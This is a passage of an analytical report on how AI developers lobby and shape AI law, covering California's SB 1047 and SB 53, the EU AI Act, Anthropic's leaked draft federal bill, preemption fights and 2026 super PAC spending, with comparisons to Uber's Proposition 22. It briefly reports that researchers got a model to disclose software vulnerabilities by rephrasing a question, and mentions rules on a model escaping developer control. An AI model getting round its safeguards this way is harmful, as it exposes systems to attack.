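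Little changed on most of the issues. Whether a side was defending the existing policy predicted its success better than its wealth did. In *Does Money Buy Power?*, an earlier version of the book's analysis of money, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) found almost no correlation between a group's resources and its success, though businesses did slightly better than other groups. When the team compared sides on the same issue, the richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the measure of wealth.

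One reason is that rich groups are often on the same side as poor ones. Telephone companies, for example, wanted Congress to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills dating from the Spanish-American War. They recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups, and nobody organized against them. The House passed the bill with only two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone. Groups also spend more when they see a rival mobilize, so both sides in a major fight tend to be well funded.

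The comparison of richer and poorer sides covers at most 65 issues, because the others had no active conflict or no comparable sides. With so few issues, a result of 56% is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 68%. The result is strong evidence against the idea that the richer side nearly always wins, but it does not rule out a moderate advantage.

Kang estimated the effect of lobbying money more directly, and tracked individual policies because Congress often moves them between bills. A tax credit for solar energy, for instance, appeared in an energy bill that failed and then became law as part of the 2008 bailout of the financial industry. Lobbying reports show a company's total spending but not how it divided the money among policies. Kang therefore built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide whether to lobby on each policy and how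 much to spend. The chance that a policy becomes law is:

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

π is the policy's chance of being adopted without lobbying, F is the effect of its supporters' spending and A is the effect of its opponents' spending. Kang estimates that when a coalition spends ten times as much, its effect only about doubles. The table gives the largest change that one coalition could make if no others lobbied.

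| Spending on one policy | Largest increase in its chance, by a supporter | Largest decrease in its chance, by an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 percentage points | 0.40 percentage points |
| $3 million | 0.050 percentage points | 1.19 percentage points |

Kang estimated that all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average. Lobbying coalitions still earned estimated returns of 137% to 152% on their spending, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. Suppose a bill would cost a company $800 million, and $300,000 of lobbying cuts the bill's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the lobbying saves the company $800,000, or $500,000 after subtracting what it spent.

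The estimated returns depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Kang assumed that each coalition keeps spending until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. Because earlier dollars do more than the last one, this assumption almost guarantees a positive return, so the estimate can't show that companies are right to lobby. Kang also acknowledged that the opponents' advantage may disappear under a different formula for the chance of enactment.

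If energy policy is a guide, Karnofsky could leave one company's lobbying out of a forecast for a typical proposal and get nearly the same odds. Even that small effect might make lobbying profitable, so it can still matter when the company decides whether to lobby.

Kang's follow-up of the failed policies also supports Karnofsky's emphasis on outside events. Only two of the 493 failed policies became law in the next four years. Both were measures to prevent oil spills, and only opponents had lobbied on them in 2007–2008. Congress passed them in 2010 after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The spill was not part of the lobbyists' plans, though it was within the industry's control. Similarly, a model made by an AI developer, Anthropic, changed the politics of AI in 2026.

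An average over hundreds of proposals, most of which were never close to passing, may be a poor guide to how lobbying affects a major bill. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. Companies that expected to lose from the bill again lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. According to EPIC's page on Ashwin Rode, one of the economists who studied the bill, the researchers used a prediction market to estimate how it would change each company's value. They put the average return on lobbying above 400%.

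The FRONTIER Act is more like Waxman–Markey than a typical energy proposal, because it covers a whole industry and a few companies have a lot at stake. But the 13 points are the combined effect of all the companies that lobbied. Each company's own effect could have been small, like a single wheat grower's effect on the world price.

### What a rule contains

Kang's method could miss a company's influence over the details of a law. Kang merged proposals that dealt with the same issue and affected the coalitions in the same direction, so a one-year and a three-year extension of a tax credit could count as one policy. If lobbyists got a three-year extension cut to one year, the data would show only that the policy passed. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, a summary for general readers, Kang called the effect of lobbying on the content of legislation an important topic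 for future research.

Federal agencies provide better evidence on details, because researchers can compare a proposed rule with the final version and check whether the changes match what commenters requested. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business comments, but not other comments, influenced the content of final rules. The influence of business also grew as its share of the comments rose. Earlier researchers had found little sign of a bias toward business.

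The result fits the critics' view that industry shapes its own rules, but it doesn't show that the public lost, because businesses may have pointed out more mistakes. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which is the kind of help that supporters of open lobbying have in mind. To tell help from capture, researchers would have to judge whether each change improved the rule.

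Companies get another chance to influence a rule when the White House budget office reviews it. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. They found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such pattern for public interest groups.

Businesses often face little opposition on technical rules. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 EPA proceedings on toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules would protect submitted only a few general comments.

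Newer research gives some reason to doubt that public comments change rules much. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the time agencies referred to public comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love attributes this to officials answering comments so that they can defend the rule in court. Large computer analyses of comments have also found, at best, weak links between what commenters wanted and what the final rules contained.

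The research gives stronger evidence that businesses influence the details of rules than that one company's money has a large effect on whether a typical bill passes. But the evidence on details comes mostly from agencies and the evidence on passage from Congress, and none of these researchers measured both for the same rule. Influence over details can also be hard to separate from influence over passage, because an amendment that weakens a bill may win it enough votes to pass.

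A developer might reasonably assume that its lobbying barely changes the odds that Congress passes an AI law, but it could still be wrong to assume the same about how the law defines a covered model. The critics' complaint about hidden influence is therefore most plausible for definitions, thresholds and exemptions. Forecasting only that new laws may come leaves out these details.

### How companies respond to political risk

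Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, analyzed 178,173 quarterly conference calls in which 7,357 companies listed in the United States discussed their results with investors between 2002 and 2016. They counted two-word phrases typical of political writing, such as "the constitution," that appeared within ten words of a term for risk or uncertainty. They gave more weight to the most typical phrases and adjusted for the length of the call.

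When this measure of political risk rose by one standard deviation, the company's lobbying spending was 18.6% higher in the next quarter, and its campaign donations were 8.7% higher. Companies with more political risk also hired more slowly and invested slightly less. Talk of other kinds of risk did not predict more lobbying or donations. When the researchers sorted political risk into eight topics, such as health care, a similar rise in risk on one topic was associated with an 11% increase in the chance that the company would lobby on that topic in the next quarter.

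Hassan and colleagues found that companies facing political risk cut back in case a rule went against them, and also tried to change the rule. Larger companies made most of the donations, while smaller ones cut hiring more sharply. A large AI developer that warns investors about regulation is therefore likely to be lobbying too, which supports critics' concern about warnings that omit the lobbying. However, the researchers did not claim that political risk caused the lobbying or test whether the lobbying worked.

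The researchers also applied their measure to the part of companies' annual reports where managers discuss the results. It predicted companies' actions less well there than in the calls, perhaps because lawyers and managers script the reports more closely. This is another reason not to rely on a filing alone to judge what executives believe about regulation.

### Evidence in comments on AI rules

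Developers who want to shape rules openly often argue that they have knowledge officials need. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined how much evidence companies and others give officials in public comments. They collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, very short comments and most supplementary material. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the extraction against comments labeled by hand.

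Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses. Companies may therefore be leaving legal arguments to their associations, in which case a study of only the companies' own comments would miss those arguments.

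Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory that industry captures regulators with information. That is a fair reading of the citations, but the study is a weak test of Wagner's version of the theory. The researchers compared comments of equal length and dropped extra attachments, which removed much of the volume that Wagner worried about.

They also looked at how often organizations cited their own work. Industry was not unusual in this, but 38 of the 779 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses and trade associations, accounted for 55% of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. In AI, this is partly because researchers of all kinds post papers quickly, before journals review them.

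The results do not support the claim that companies contribute knowledge, at least where the public can most easily check it. But citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a comment that revealed new facts, as McCandlish did about the computing behind Claude, might cite nothing. The business category also covers every kind of company that commented, so the averages may not describe the largest developers.

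Many of the proposals and requests had not led to any regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence changed a rule. Researchers would need to trace a developer's request through successive drafts of an AI law to test this.

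## How far AI developers have changed AI rules

Several AI laws and bills went through enough public drafts that readers can compare what developers requested with what they got. A written request followed by a matching change in the text is good evidence of influence, especially if the bill's sponsor credits the company. But other people may have asked for the same change, and developers also make requests that never enter the public record.

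### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company objected to a new state agency for advanced AI, and to letting the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any disaster had happened. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency. It also changed the bill so that, before any harm occurred, the attorney general could do little more than ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, though Anthropic did not get everything it had requested.

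Such direct evidence that a developer changed an AI bill is rare. But Anthropic was not the only critic, and the committee had its own reason to cut a new agency, since its job was to review the cost of legislation.

In December 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long post, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He called the company's strategy pragmatic and said it had sought the strictest rules that were politically realistic. Lansing describes the company as an opponent of SB 1047, which fits its position in July 2024, when it would not back the bill as written. Amodei's account fits the more favorable letter he wrote to the governor that August.

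However, the state senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1 with both provisions that Anthropic disliked, so legislators were willing to go further than the company wanted. Amodei could reply that the real obstacle was Governor Newsom, who vetoed even the weaker version.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the amended bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Newsom instead said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for, and could give the public a false sense of security. Venture capital investors and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it, so it is unclear how much the developers' opposition mattered.

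After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to focus on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it did not require developers to be able to shut down their models or to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.

SB 53 lost further provisions before it passed. One version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also reduced the number of whistleblowers the law would protect. The final text mainly protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Technology companies had long resisted mandatory audits, but the public record does not show who obtained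 these late changes.

In August 2025, OpenAI publicly asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had made certain federal or European safety commitments. The final law lets the state accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, which is much narrower than what OpenAI requested. OpenAI may have influenced this provision, but state laws often aim to avoid duplicate paperwork.

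### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely addressed general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* magazine reported in 2023. By May 2023 the European Parliament was preparing rules for general-purpose models, and Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days.

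That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Two developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder, had been France's minister for digital affairs. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties anyway, with heavier ones for the most capable models. They also provided for the Code of Practice and exempted many open-source models from some of the paperwork.

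The companies failed to keep the rules voluntary but kept a say in the details. The three governments also had their own reason to want lighter rules, since they hoped to build up European competitors to the American companies. The lobbying may have strengthened a position they already held.

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice with about a thousand participants, and the developers had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access. An early draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The final version names four such risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories decide for themselves whether their models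 pose others.

Several companies' safety frameworks already covered weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control. The overlap with the Code could reflect lobbying or the drafters' own opinions. The drafters' leaders included Yoshua Bengio, who already believed that AI might escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that it did not get what it wanted from the drafting.

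In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. The proposal did not change the timetable for developers of general-purpose models.

The companies made their request before the Commission changed its position, but several other things also preceded the change. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Some member states and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wanted a delay, and the American government was pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. The timing of the request is therefore weak evidence that AI developers influenced the Commission, particularly because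 the proposal did not delay the duties aimed most directly at them.

### Company practice as legal duty

Developers have influenced AI law more visibly through their safety frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. It mentioned its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

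*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research organization CSIS, compares state bills with the EU's rules and companies' voluntary frameworks. It finds that the states' most demanding bills gained little support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with language close to that of California's SB 53 and cut the largest fine to $3 million. Technology companies and investors had lobbied her to weaken or veto the bill. She also had her own reason to copy California, because matching laws would strengthen the states' case for a common standard.

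Lawmakers may favor existing practices because companies have shown that they are feasible, as Karnofsky argued. Or bills based on these practices may pass because they demand little new from companies, which therefore don't oppose them. Developers influence the law in both cases, either by setting an example or by limiting what can pass. The CSIS comparison is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that opposition mattered, since the bill also required a written safety protocol but added duties that the companies had not volunteered for.

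Governments also helped to create the practices. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. Governments and developers have therefore influenced each other. Officials requested a voluntary document, which legislators later made compulsory.

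Lawmakers can require AI companies to do more than they already do, as Illinois has done. The Illinois law follows those of California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), but also requires the kind of yearly audit that California had dropped. Governor Pritzker said Congress had not passed a similar law because many of its members were "captive to special interests."

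A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. When developers disagree, their lobbying may partly cancel out, and a legislator who wants a stricter bill can point to one company that would accept it.

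### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called on governments to require testing for catastrophic risks, outside evaluation and regular disclosure. According to Quartz (2026), the company wanted existing state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its proposal. Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. *Politico* published the draft on October 16.

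Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Only the Commerce Department could ask a court for an order blocking a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

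Anthropic took the two figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophes that a developer has to assess and plan for, even if they are not imminent. Anthropic's draft bill uses them to set when the government may step in. A figure that works for planning can be too high for intervention. For example, officials could not use the bill to block a model that they expected to enable a cyberattack that would cost $800 million and injure nobody.

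The draft also relied on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

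Hashim and other critics measured the draft against the FRONTIER Act:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, for 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding |
| Who can be an evaluator | Organizations that certify themselves | Organizations that meet federal requirements |
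| State laws on frontier AI | Largely displaced; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Largely displaced, without the added bar on suspending models |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that evaluators without licensing requirements would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Lenient evaluators would also weaken the power to block models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the evaluator a developer chose would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator missed a danger, the Commerce Department might have no evidence to take to court.

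Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected to the court procedure. The draft required the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. Calvin thought courts would probably find it harder to restrict a model under the draft than under existing law. Judges might consider the danger anyway, since the department would be in court to prove it, but the draft's wording still favored the developer.

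Hashim also criticized the draft for being rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what made a model safe. Because the bill would displace state laws on the subject, only Congress could tighten the rules later. That was odd for a company that expected AI to advance very quickly. However, states would have kept their powers on whistleblowers, child safety and ordinary lawsuits for damages.

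Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson told *Politico* that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Four days after the report, Mowshowitz published a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft put the June framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked what it would look like as a bill. He added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas about pacing were not ready to become law.

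Cimino promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He argued that the power to block models was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it.

Anthropic's own experience gave grounds for the worry about abuse. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department had restricted its two newest models. An administration that disliked Anthropic could invoke a safety law against it for political reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken or malicious order could keep a company's main product off the market for 90 days, even though the bill requires a written finding.

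If the government has to go to court first, a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge considers the case. Cimino compared the procedure to American law on urgent workplace hazards, under which the government also asks a court for an order and can get a temporary one without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with advanced AI would be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model at once, and the company to be able to challenge the decision quickly in court afterwards, which would still protect it from abuse.

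The draft also might not have protected Anthropic from the kind of action it faced in June, when the Commerce Department used an export control. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he was right, a hostile administration could have avoided the court by using those powers again. The draft's limits would then have mainly restrained officials who wanted to block a model on safety grounds.

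In his December post, Amodei went further than Cimino. He acknowledged that Anthropic should not have presented the text in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He now wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. He also promised to support internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and rules that could delay a model on safety grounds.

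The episode is strong evidence that Anthropic tried to shape federal law, but there is no sign that the draft changed the FRONTIER Act. The clearest effect was that Anthropic changed its own position after the leak exposed it to criticism. Terry (2026) reported on December 1, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's latest proposals had been received coolly outside the company.

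### Federal preemption

Most of the industry mainly wanted the federal government to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it, while Amodei called it "too blunt." The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

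The vote was a clear defeat for four of the richest companies in the world, but the Senate might well have voted the same way if Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had stayed silent. State attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did many Republican governors, and some senators feared that it would block laws protecting children and musicians.

Supporters of preemption tried again, this time by adding it to a defense bill, but failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so companies that wanted preemption still needed Congress to pass it.

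By June 2026 the proposal had changed. A draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, would have displaced state laws for three years in exchange for federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group thought those rules did too little. In the same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation and Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before the blueprint.

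Such close timing makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. OpenAI may have helped prompt the federal proposals, or it may have known they were coming and wanted to affect the discussion. An earlier draft of the bill with OpenAI's comments on it would be better evidence than the order of publication.

Companies had access to the congressional aides drafting a federal AI bill. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, describes an industry-funded visit to Austin by a dozen aides, some of whom worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state rules. The visit fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help for busy offices. It gave the companies an opportunity to influence the bill, but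 it isn't evidence that they changed the text.

Developers' positions had also changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to examine the most advanced models before release. In 2025 most of the industry had tried to remove state rules without any federal replacement. A year later, the deal on offer required it to accept federal duties in return. This suggests that the companies had adapted to the politics at least as much as they had changed them.

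### Money in the 2026 midterms

Developers, their executives and their investors also tried to influence who would be elected to vote on these bills. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light federal rules in place of separate state ones. Its main donors included Brockman and the venture capital company Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to the rival Public First network, which supported candidates who favored AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

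Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. The spending figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which used federal election filings, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

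Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's most prominent success. The result alone does not show that its advertisements defeated him, because he faced several strong opponents and Public First spent on his side. His defeat did not weaken the RAISE Act, which was already law, but Leading the Future may have hoped to frighten other legislators away from writing similar bills. Pritzker signed the Illinois law within weeks of the primary, so the warning did not work there. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

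The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, though it had reported $34 million in cash. The filings may not show all of the spending, because Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

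Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White found that their candidates won all the safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races supported candidates who lost. A high overall success rate can therefore be misleading. For example, if a committee supports 90 candidates in safe seats, who all win, and 10 in close races, of whom 3 win, it can advertise a success rate of 93%, even though it won only 30% of the races its money might have affected.

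The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and its own side had lost the most expensive primary. The national swing to the Democrats, rather than AI policy, could explain many of the Republican defeats.

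Donors may still gain influence by supporting a candidate who is certain to win, since the legislator might be more willing to meet them afterwards or to avoid offending them. If that was the aim, the election results don't show whether the donations succeeded, and researchers would have to compare the supported legislators' votes on AI bills with those of similar colleagues. Those votes have not happened yet, because the Congress the legislators were elected to does not meet until January 2027.

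### Where developers lost

Developers lost most clearly when the government acted against a single company. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms but could not get its own accepted. In September 2026, the appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of the company. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had already said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

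The Commerce Department's order in June was more sudden. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to contest the order. It argued that the security flaw behind the order was minor and that competitors' models could reveal the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting the company, pointing out that defenders also use such models to find flaws in their own code.

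This expertise and prominence did not prevent the order, so a planner at Anthropic would have been right to treat sudden government action as a risk the company could not control. OpenAI faced the same risk. Axios reported that fears about cyberattacks led officials to improvise again that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though the administration publicly favored deregulation.

The industry's defeat was less complete on the state laws. Business and technology associations opposed SB 53, but California passed it, and New York passed the RAISE Act despite similar opposition. Both final laws demanded less than earlier versions had. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, and New York lowered the fines in the RAISE Act.

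One developer can also prompt government action against another. Media reports cited by Roytburg traced the June order to researchers at Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sold competing models. The researchers found they could get Fable to disclose software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon may have been sincerely worried, and by some accounts it told Anthropic first. But if the reports are right, Amazon's approach to the government partly caused an order that Anthropic had to treat as outside its control.

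## Cases from ride-hailing, banking and pharmaceuticals

AI laws are still too new for anyone to measure who has benefited from developers' influence over them. Ride-hailing companies, banks and drug makers have longer records. They too warned investors about rules they were trying to change, and researchers have since studied what happened to drivers' pay, banks' safety and patients' health.

### Uber and Proposition 22

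Uber built its business on treating drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance that employees get. In 2018 the California Supreme Court made this harder to defend. In a case about the delivery company Dynamex, it ruled that a company could treat workers as contractors only if it showed that they were free from its control, did work outside its usual business and had an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second condition was hard for Uber to meet because its usual business was giving rides.

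In the prospectus for its May 2019 public offering, Uber warned that reclassifying drivers as employees would force it to "fundamentally change our business model." It had 3.9 million drivers worldwide, according to Fortune (2019), and expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million to settle classification claims by tens of thousands of them. Uber attributed the risk to lawsuits, government agencies and changes in the law. The passage does not mention any effort by Uber to influence the law, although Bloomberg had reported in August 2018 that Uber, Lyft and other companies were lobbying leading California Democrats to weaken the Dynamex ruling.

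California's legislature wrote the court's test into Assembly Bill 5, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2019. The companies responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, that would keep app-based drivers as contractors and give them a few new benefits. DoorDash gave the campaign $30 million on October 28, and Uber and Lyft gave the same amount two days later, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022* (2020).

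Uber's next annual report repeated the warning about drivers but added that Uber and other companies had filed a ballot initiative and that "the measure may not pass." The passage still did not mention the $30 million. By then the initiative was public, and investors could hardly judge the danger from Assembly Bill 5 without knowing about it. Uber had left its earlier lobbying out of this risk factor and disclosed its influence there only after taking a formal, public step. Even then, it presented the campaign only as something that could fail, as is usual in a risk factor.

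The two sides raised $224.3 million over Proposition 22, making it the most expensive ballot measure in California's history. Uber contributed $58.4 million, DoorDash $51.9 million and Lyft $48.9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles* (2020). The labor unions that led the opposition raised $16 million.

The companies also threatened to leave California. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as contractors. Both prepared to suspend rides in the state, but an appeals court put the order on hold. The threat was easier to believe from Uber, which earned about 5% of its revenue in California, than from Lyft, which earned about 16%. These percentages are from the brokerage Wedbush, cited in *Uber and Lyft shares soar after a California labor-protections vote* (Wahba, 2020). The appeals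 court upheld the order in October, but the next month 58.6% of voters approved Proposition 22.

Money seems to matter more in ballot contests than in Congress, where Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side won only about half the time. In the ten costliest ballot contests on the *Los Angeles Times* list, the better-funded side won nine, losing only on a cigarette tax that passed in 2016 despite the tobacco companies' opposition. But in six of those nine wins, the better-funded side was defeating a proposed change, and the list leaves out cheaper contests. Proposition 22 overturned a law, although it let the companies keep operating as they always had.

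Investors thought the victory was worth far more than it cost. KSAT, a Texas television station, reported that the combined market value of Uber and Lyft rose by $10 billion the day after the vote, about 93 times what the two had contributed. The whole stock market rose that day, so the gain overstates the value of the victory. But share prices already reflected some chance of a win. If investors had put that chance at 60%, for example, the jump would reflect only the remaining 40% of the measure's value. The rise also doesn't show what the campaign money achieved, because the measure might have passed with less.

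The courts took almost four years to settle whether the measure was valid. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, ruling that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation. A divided appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously held that voters could also legislate on the subject. Liu (2024), writing for the court in *Castellanos v. State of California*, left open whether the measure could restrict what the legislature did later.

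That open question matters because the companies had made their rule very hard to change. Legislators can amend Proposition 22 only by a seven-eighths vote in each house, and only in ways that further its purpose. Under its terms, changing the rule that drivers are contractors does not further that purpose, so that change would require another public vote.

It is harder to establish whether drivers gained. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the records of 1,088 drivers who used an independent app to track their earnings in January 2022. The table shows median hourly pay after expenses, counting time spent waiting for requests.

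| Drivers | California, without tips | Other areas, without tips | California, with tips | Other areas, with tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | $7.12 | $10.64 | $9.09 | $12.94 |
| Deliveries | $5.93 | $0.48 | $13.62 | $9.87 |

Passenger drivers earned less in California than in Boston, Chicago and Seattle, while delivery drivers earned more. These gaps do not measure the effect of Proposition 22, because these places differ in other ways and Seattle had its own minimum pay rule for drivers.

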